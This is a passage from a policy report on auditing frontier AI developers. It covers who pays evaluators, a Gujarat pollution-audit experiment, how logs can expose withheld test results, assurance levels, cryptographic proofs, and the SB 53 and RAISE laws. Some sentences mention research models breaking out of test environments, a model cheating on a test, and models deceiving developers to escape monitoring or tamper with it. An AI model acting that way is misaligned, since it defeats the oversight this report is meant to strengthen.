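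The dismissals could affect what outside evaluators learn in both cases. If employees aren't sure what they can share, their safest choice is to say little, even about tests that the evaluator has a right to know about. A written list of prohibited subjects, like the categories Anthropic uses for METR, would give employees clearer protection and still let the company punish real leaks.

### What happens after an evaluator reports

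An evaluator's finding reduces risk only if the developer acts on it, and there is little public evidence of whether developers do. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An agreement that ends when the evaluator submits its report leaves the company to judge its own fixes. The same problem would arise in capability testing if a developer added safeguards after an alarming result and then reported, without an outside retest, that they worked.

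Corrections can also hide the original problem. Anthropic gave METR a revised version of its sabotage report on 3 March 2026, about three weeks after the first. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differ. It did the same for the report on automated research, and recommended that readers use its original review. If METR had published only a review of the corrected text, readers might never have learned about the survey answer Anthropic miscounted.

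## Who appoints and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with full publication rights can still tone down a finding or leave out one it isn't sure of. It has more reason to do so if the developer chose it, pays it and decides whether to invite it back.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an evaluator has an alarming result and is thinking about playing it down. Let V be the value of its future work with the developer, and d the amount by which plain reporting would lower its chance of getting that work. Let b be the chance that somebody repeats the test, and L the evaluator's loss if the repeat exposes it. An evaluator that cared only about its own interests would play the result down whenever

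d × V > b × L.

If the future work is worth $1 million and plain reporting lowers the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points, reporting plainly costs the evaluator $300,000 on average. With a 20% chance of a repeat test, exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $1.5 million to outweigh that. Most evaluators also care about getting the answer right, so this calculation shows their financial incentive but doesn't predict what they will do.

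An evaluator whose fixed fee is agreed before the test is still under pressure, because the developer can give the next contract to someone else. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they don't affect whether the developer hires Apollo again.

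A developer can also gain from choosing its evaluator even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators would score the same model at 15%, 25% and 35% because they use different agent software and token budgets. A developer that knows their methods can appoint the first one to get the lowest score.

Evaluators may also have personal ties to the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators recruited from AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and that others may hope for a job at a company they assess. Friendships are harder to regulate. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Embedding evaluators inside a company could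 strengthen these ties. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But evaluators who avoid close contact with staff learn less from them.

### Refusing the developer's money

METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AISI, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it does use a large amount of free computing from AI companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

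Refusing payment removes the fee from V in the inequality, but V still includes the free computing and the access to unreleased models. An evaluator that loses that access can't do most of this work, however much money it has from donors.

The same dependence affects evaluators' working conditions. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, although the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four of the five days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

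Independent funding still helps. An evaluator that depends on the developer's fees may have to close if it publishes an unwelcome finding and loses the developer's goodwill, while one funded by donations can keep paying its staff.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives is in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), for which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The average factory paid about 24,000, so some auditors probably never took the pollution readings.

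The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for new terms, which had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
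- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories on the old terms, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups.

| | Old terms | New terms |
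|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over repeats, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them, since auditors still reported far more soot and dust readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

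Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new terms. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories on the new terms were also polluting less than those on the old terms, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many probably remained over the limit. Part of the difference comes from a few factories on the old terms with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give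 good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if they were paid from a central pool. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

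There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution on the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, relative to the old terms and the existing trend. But every auditor on the new terms became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also reported more accurately at factories on the old terms, which suggests that fear of another check mattered.

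A central fund for AI evaluators would copy only one of the four parts, so its proponents can't claim that it would achieve the 80% reduction. The Gujarat auditors also received nearly twice the usual fee, which may have helped by covering the cost of the work.

### How far Gujarat resembles AI testing

The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to the terms of their appointment. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

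The 29-point gap is not an estimate of how often AI evaluators mislead. Gujarat's auditors often seem to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators, who are more likely to be tempted to choose mild wording or a weak test set-up than to make up a score.

Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to work on the new terms than the researchers needed. There are roughly as many AI evaluators worldwide, but they specialise, so SecureBio can't replace METR on a test of autonomous behaviour. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, random assignment will give the developer the one it prefers half the time.

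Pollution readings follow a standard method, and a second team can sample the same pipe. AI tests are in some ways easier to repeat, because a second evaluator can rerun the same tasks on the same saved version of a model. Rerunning them would catch invented or miscounted results. But it wouldn't settle a dispute about scoring, such as how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, or show that a set-up was too weak if both evaluators used it.

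Gujarat's bonus rewarded agreement with the second measurement, which could do harm in AI testing. If one evaluator found a way to make a model complete a hacking task and the second evaluator missed it, the first would lose its bonus even though it had done the better job. A fairer rule would let the first evaluator hand over its transcripts and method, and would count the success if the second could reproduce it.

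Finally, the Gujarat regulator punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once, so factories had a reason to act on an honest report. Even there, about 30% of factories on the new terms submitted no audit in a given year. Some had closed or said that the rule didn't apply to them, but others risked punishment. Better terms for AI evaluators won't affect a developer that commissions no evaluation, and they won't make a developer act on a bad result.

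### Other ways to appoint and fund evaluators

Each arrangement leaves somebody able to suppress a finding.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who could suppress a finding, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer, by hiring a lenient evaluator or not renewing a strict one |
| Philanthropic funding | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | The developer, by refusing access; a donor, by ending its support |
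| Pooled industry levy | The fund | The fund's managers, by choosing lenient evaluators; developers, by leaving if the fund is voluntary |
| Government institute | The government | Officials, by classifying a report or not testing a favoured company |
| Random or rotating assignment | A lottery or timetable | Whoever decides which evaluators are eligible, by excluding strict ones |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, by keeping the report confidential; the developer, by going without insurance |

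Donors can bias results in either direction. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risks may prefer evaluators who find them, while a donor with investments in AI may prefer evaluators who don't. Having many donors, as METR does, limits the influence of any one.

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for paying evaluators from a pooled fund. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them, so developers could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. But developers could still control evaluators' access to their models. The proposal also relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund. A compulsory levy would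 be safer, because a company couldn't stop paying after an unfavorable report.

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators who work with a single company, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. But rotation may not be enough. Gujarat's rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors still reported falsely on a large scale. The factory also chose the next auditor, so audit firms gained by being known as lenient. Rotation is more useful if someone other than the developer chooses the replacement.

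Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, but a government may want its own AI companies to succeed. It can also let developers hide results, even when it chooses the evaluator. In early 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could take the tests and then "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. A developer could therefore share good results and keep bad ones to itself.

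An insurer wants an accurate test, since it loses money if it underestimates a risk. Koivula and Tlaie trace the German inspection bodies known as TÜV to an association that local businessmen founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. AI is harder to insure because one failure could cause damage around the world. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount from a $1 billion disaster as from a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between them. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws. An insurer also has no particular reason to tell the public what it finds.

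The most promising approach for AI is probably to combine a compulsory levy with a public body that chooses among qualified evaluators and pays a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would copy most of the Gujarat package. Nobody has tried it on frontier models, and evaluators would still need a right of access that developers couldn't withdraw.

### Money and staff in late 2026

Money is becoming less of a constraint for METR, the best-known nonprofit. Its *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. Commitments may cover several years, so this isn't an annual budget, but it is more than Koivula and Tlaie's levy would collect from any one developer. The rest of the sector has no settled source of funds. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the companies' plans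 to embed evaluators left open who would pay for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

Commercial firms are starting to evaluate AI systems. In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Accenture was already in a multi-year partnership with Anthropic, according to TechInformed. The two had set up a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and agreed to give tens of thousands of Accenture developers Anthropic's coding tool. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation work didn't mention this potential conflict of interest.

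The closest precedent is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recall that it earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. A firm as large as Accenture could easily afford to lose one evaluation contract, which gives it some independence that a small nonprofit lacks. But an alarming report on Claude could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps to sell. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence condition would rule out this arrangement.

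Large firms can buy expertise that nonprofits have to recruit person by person. In January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI company with about 400 staff, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Not all of them would be evaluators, but METR, whose work included assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, listed 25 technical staff on its website in November, not counting its leadership.

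More money won't quickly produce more people who can do this work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few people outside the developers have that experience. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies. A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the best evaluators, more than a rule requiring them to sell their shares, disclose their other ties and stay out of assessments of recent employers.

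## Auditing the records for missing results

Even an independent, well-funded evaluator that is free to publish can judge only the results it knows about. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments, which nobody outside the companies could have discovered, according to Holz in *Who checks what AI can do?* To find a test result that a developer has left out, an outside body similarly has to audit the developer, which means checking its claims and records against a stated standard.

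### Accuracy and completeness

An auditor can check whether each reported result is correct or whether any result is missing. Financial auditors treat these as separate checks because the first starts from the report and goes back to the underlying records, while the second starts from the records and goes to the report.

To check accuracy, the auditor picks entries from a company's accounts and traces each one to evidence, such as an invoice. This can't reveal a debt the company left out, because there is no entry to pick. To check completeness, the auditor starts from records the company keeps for other reasons, such as warehouse delivery notes, and looks for each one in the accounts. If the warehouse numbers these notes, a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing.

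An auditor of AI tests can check accuracy by starting from the model report. To check for missing results, the auditor needs a test list that the developer did not write for the audit, and a way to tell whether that list is complete.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A developer could add the claim that it has published every dangerous capability test it ran on a model. An auditor could falsify this claim by finding one unreported test, but finding none would only make the claim more likely to be true.

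### A worked audit

Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 6 of 50 hacking tasks (12%), well below a 25% threshold. An auditor wants to know whether the developer ran any other dangerous capability tests in the ten weeks before release.

The auditor first obtains the full list of evaluation jobs. The company's scheduling software logs every program that runs on its chips, and other logs record which jobs opened the model's weights and the stored test tasks. A job that opened both was probably a test. The auditor finds 1,200 such jobs.

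The logs might have gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power to see whether it was used as described. This works better for finding hidden training runs than hidden tests. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 16.8 million chip-hours in ten weeks. If the logs account for 99.9% of them, 16,800 remain unexplained. Assuming a price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the $2,500 hacking test in the sample registration would use about 1,000 chip-hours, so the gap could hide 16 such tests. The access logs for the weights are therefore more useful for finding hidden tests.

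Next, the auditor matches the jobs to the registered plans and published results.

| Jobs | Number |
|---|---|
| Match a registered test with a published result | 980 |
| Match a registered test with a stated reason for having no result | 60 |
| No match | 160 |
| **Total** | **1,200** |

Most unmatched jobs will have a harmless explanation, since engineers often start jobs that crash or only check that a tool works. The auditor opens 40 of the 160 at random. Of these, 25 crashed or were trial runs, and 13 tested an older model. The other two are parts of a hacking test that the developer never registered or reported. The auditor then searches the remaining 120 jobs and finds six more parts. Across the eight jobs, the model solved 17 of 50 tasks (34%), which is over the threshold.

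The auditor now questions the engineer who ran the test. She says her team dropped the test because 20 of the tasks accidentally contained hints. The auditor can check this against the results. The model solved 5 of the 20 tasks with hints and 12 of the 30 without. Removing the flawed tasks raises the score to 40%, so the flaw, though real, doesn't explain the result.

This step depends on staff feeling able to talk. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, wrote afterwards that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who report a serious omission.

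To check accuracy, the auditor also reruns some of the published tests on the saved version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors commonly choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The auditor should add some at random, so that the developer can't predict which results will be checked. Suppose the published score on the hacking test was 6 out of 50 and the rerun gives 8. Two runs of the same test would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time by chance, so the difference is no reason to doubt the published score.

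Finally, the auditor states what it did not check. Here, that includes anything before the ten-week period, tests on contractors' computers, and tests in which people typed questions into an ordinary chat window. If the developer had refused to open some of the jobs, the auditor would list those too. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. They cite as precedents two financial auditing standards, under which an auditor that can't get enough evidence qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. That is milder than assuming the worst, but it prevents the company from advertising a clean audit.

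### How many jobs to open

The auditor was fairly likely to find the hidden test because the developer had split it into eight jobs. Let N be the number of unmatched jobs, h the number that belong to hidden tests, and n the number the auditor opens at random. The chance of opening at least one hidden job is

1 − C(N − h, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 160 unmatched jobs, this gives:

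| Jobs opened | 1 hidden job | 4 hidden jobs | 8 hidden jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 13% | 42% | 67% |
| 40 | 25% | 69% | 91% |
| 80 | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 160 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a hidden test ran entirely as one job, the chance of finding it is the share of jobs that the auditor opens. The chance is lower if the auditor doesn't always recognise a hidden test. For example, an auditor who opens 40 of 160 jobs and recognises a hidden test half the time has a 12.5% chance of catching it.

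Finding no hidden tests in a sample gives limited reassurance. If the auditor opens 40 of the 160 jobs and finds none, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than 10 of the 160 belong to hidden tests, but 10 jobs could easily include the most alarming result the developer ever got.

The auditor is more likely to find hidden jobs if it focuses on those long enough to include a test. Suppose 60 of the unmatched jobs ended too quickly to include one. If the auditor opens 40 of the other 100, its chance of finding at least one of the eight hidden jobs rises from 91% to 99%. A developer who knew this rule could split its tests into very short jobs, so the auditor should still open a few of the short ones.

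In this case the auditor should probably open all 160 unmatched jobs. At half an hour each, that would take one person two working weeks. Sampling makes more sense for a developer with tens of thousands of unmatched jobs, though a small random sample would probably miss a single test.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

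| Level | What auditors get | What they could detect | What they could miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months; black-box access to several model versions; limited internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation | Achievable now |
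| AAL-2 | At least some months; grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; compute records; interviews across teams | Cherry-picked test results; carelessness; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access; detailed logs; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
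| AAL-4 | Continuous access; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure and fairly small hidden jobs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

The paper considered AAL-1 the peak of practice in January 2026. At that level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can't check completeness. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Some contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and so could gain from wider auditing.

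The claim that AAL-2 can detect cherry-picking needs a qualification. Auditors at this level reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations, which checks accuracy but would miss a test that the company left off the list. They also see samples of the testing logs, which can reveal an omission, but only if the auditors draw the samples themselves from a full list. The worked audit therefore needs somewhat better access to logs than AAL-2 guarantees, but far less access than the inspections of AAL-4 involve.

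Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers a company's best-known model but misses a riskier one. A developer might also have research versions, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. In the worked audit, searching only for the released version's exact name would have missed tests on a slightly earlier version with the same abilities.

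Practice has moved on since January, and METR's access at Anthropic now has some features of AAL-2. But recent plans for embedded evaluators mostly concern other risks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends starting with how developers monitor their own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models are aligned. An evaluator could assess all three areas without checking whether the developer had published all its tests for biological weapons capabilities.

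### A narrower job for outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment a smaller role. It lists only three functions: confirmatory assessment, robustness assessment, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. Its account explicitly leaves out broader auditing practices and checks of legal compliance. It says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, and that developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

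Confirmation by outsiders comes closest to an audit. They can repeat tests, review the methods, or carry out a "holistic review" of the argument from the results to a safety conclusion. In a holistic review, they look for common reasoning mistakes, including using favourable data selectively and dismissing contradictory findings.

Reviewing a developer's internal documents could reveal that it ran ten tests but based its conclusion on the best three. The review wouldn't reveal the other seven if the developer left them out of the documents, because reviewers rely on what the developer supplies. The Forum similarly acknowledges that documentation shows how a system is meant to work but may not show how it works in practice.

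These three functions are useful, and a developer far below every threshold may not need much more. But a developer just below a threshold has the strongest reason to omit a bad result, and none of the functions includes a search for omissions.

Better access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will search the records. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about such promises. In the worked audit, the auditor had access to the hidden test from the first day, because it appeared in eight lines of a 1,200-line log. Those lines became evidence only when the auditor compared them with the published results and opened the files.

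### Proving a score without revealing the model

Cryptography could take over some of the accuracy checks. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to model testing in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, similar to the hash of a secret plan. It then runs the model on public questions and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

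Slow proving was long the main obstacle. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It also cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time on this model as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. A developer can therefore prove a finished answer of that length in minutes rather than days by proving it in a single pass.

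Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) describes a different method, in which the developer commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values along one path through the model and the weights involved. This is extremely quick but exposes a small part of the model.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Hides the weights? |
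|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for about 2,000 tokens | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token, or roughly 30–50 seconds for 2,000 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, as cited in *Sable* | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 picoseconds per parameter used and token | Yes |
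| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus a fraction of a millisecond for each value revealed | Not those on the path |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table shows progress only roughly. A faster chip accounts for part of *Sable*'s advantage over zkLLM.

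At FlashProve's rate, each token from a frontier model would take 0.056 seconds to prove if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. That parameter count is a guess, since leading developers rarely publish the figure. Proving a dangerous capability test of 400 short questions, at 500 tokens each, would take about three hours on one high-end chip. Proving a hacking test with 250 attempts of 1 million tokens each would take about 3,900 chip-hours, or around $10,000 at the price assumed earlier. The hacking test could cost far more to prove, because FlashProve handled only 1,024 tokens at a time and long texts need much more work per token.

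Researchers are also developing proofs about how a developer trained a model. Brundage and colleagues list such proofs among the evidence for AAL-3. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports them for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, and committing to the weights took about another two minutes per billion parameters.

A proof of a score covers the model's calculations but not the simulated network that the model attacked, and it can't show that the evaluators used a good prompt. Someone also has to check that the model on sale has the same weights as the one in the proof. Most importantly for selective reporting, each proof covers only one score. A developer could run ten tests, produce ten valid proofs and publish only the one for the lowest score, which would be more convincing with a proof but no more representative of the ten results.

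Attested hardware offers a similar guarantee. A chip runs the test in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, and signs a statement of which weights and software it used. This avoids lengthy calculations, but readers have to trust the chip's security and its manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a version on Nvidia H100 chips, designed to hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the developer. So far they have used it only on small systems that were not in production. As with mathematical proofs, the developer can still choose which signed statements to publish.

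### A log that includes every run

To close that gap, the developer would need a log that includes every run and that nobody can alter unnoticed. Hashes can provide the second property. Each time a job starts, the software adds an entry and computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ + entryᵢ),

where H and + have the same meanings as in the hash of a secret plan, and cᵢ₋₁ is the hash from the previous entry. The developer publishes the latest hash every day. If someone later deletes entry 700, every hash from that point on changes and no longer matches the published ones. The chain does the same job as the numbers on the delivery notes.

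Hashing all 1,200 entries in the worked audit would take only about a quarter of a second. This estimate assumes about 192 microseconds per hash, the speed in *NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves each layer of a model separately.

Making sure that every run enters the log is much harder, because a job that never created an entry leaves no gap in the chain. The developer could encrypt the weights and have its systems release the key only to chips that have already logged the job, but someone with an unencrypted copy could still run tests elsewhere. AAL-4 therefore also includes unannounced inspections, the dismantling of sample chips to look for tampering, and rewards for staff who report unlogged computing.

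Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost several million dollars a year, which is less than Koivula and Tlaie's levy would raise from each leading developer. The estimate may leave out much of what the developer would pay to rebuild its systems. Auditors would also learn from a complete log what the company is researching, and developers have strong commercial reasons to protect that information.

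Developers and evaluators could adopt partial versions sooner. A developer could keep its existing scheduling logs for a year and publish a daily hash of them, so that no one could delete the eight jobs in the worked audit unnoticed after the scores came in. An outside evaluator could also keep test tasks on its own server, so that each request leaves a record the developer doesn't control. These records would cover only the evaluator's tasks, and a developer that copied the tasks during one run could repeat the test without the evaluator knowing.

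Tests with human participants can be hard to find in the computer logs, where a trial with 150 novices may look like 150 people chatting with the model. An auditor would have a better chance of finding the trial in the accounts, among the payments to participants and to the laboratory that hosted them.

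## What laws and official commitments require

An outside auditor can search a developer's records only if the developer agrees or a law requires the developer to allow it. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws on reporting the risks of frontier models. The state laws require developers to publish summaries of their test results. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring all the results, but developers send the full report to a regulator rather than publishing it.

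### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under that framework, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

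A duty to summarise still lets the developer make most of the choices that can bias a finding. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the number of runs, the elicitation budget or the margin of error, and it doesn't cover tests outside the framework. If a developer ran ten hacking tests, treated three as its formal assessment and wrote that the model was "below our threshold for hacking", that sentence would probably count as a summary.

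The sentence might break a different rule, SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. If the other seven tests had put the model over the threshold, the attorney general could argue that the sentence misled by omission. The developer could reply that it acted reasonably and in good faith, which the law accepts as a defence. In the worked audit, staff dropped a test because some tasks contained hints, so the developer could claim good faith. But the model scored 40% on the tasks without hints, and a court might not find it reasonable to omit that score.

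A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules, like METR's criteria for judging redactions, don't cover results that the developer left out of the unredacted version.

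The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the summary. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, but the developer doesn't have to use any. According to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

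California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but an alarming test score doesn't count as one. Even a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

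SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. An engineer who knew that a published summary was misleading could report it to the attorney general. The law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so an engineer who told METR about a missing test would have no comparable protection under SB 53.

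A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company big enough to be liable. If an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, omitting results would still save money after the penalty for one violation, even if the state were certain to find out. Damage to the company's reputation might outweigh those savings.

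SB 53 applies the same penalty to a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the law could achieve more than its reporting rules would alone. If a developer promised in its framework to publish every dangerous capability test it starts, the attorney general could enforce that promise. But the law gives developers no reason to make it, and a vague framework is easier to comply with.

### New York and Illinois

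New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, published by the New York State Senate, matches California's rules on summaries, redactions and misleading statements almost word for word. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

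New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator, can add to the rules. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are modest, such as sending frameworks to the office, but the list isn't exhaustive, so DIGIT might be able to require a register of tests without a new law.

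DIGIT will also have technical help. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. The Act doesn't give the centre the right to test unreleased models, so the centre may need developers' permission, as other evaluators do. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

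An earlier version of the Act would have required a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version doesn't, so both states dropped audits from their laws during negotiation.

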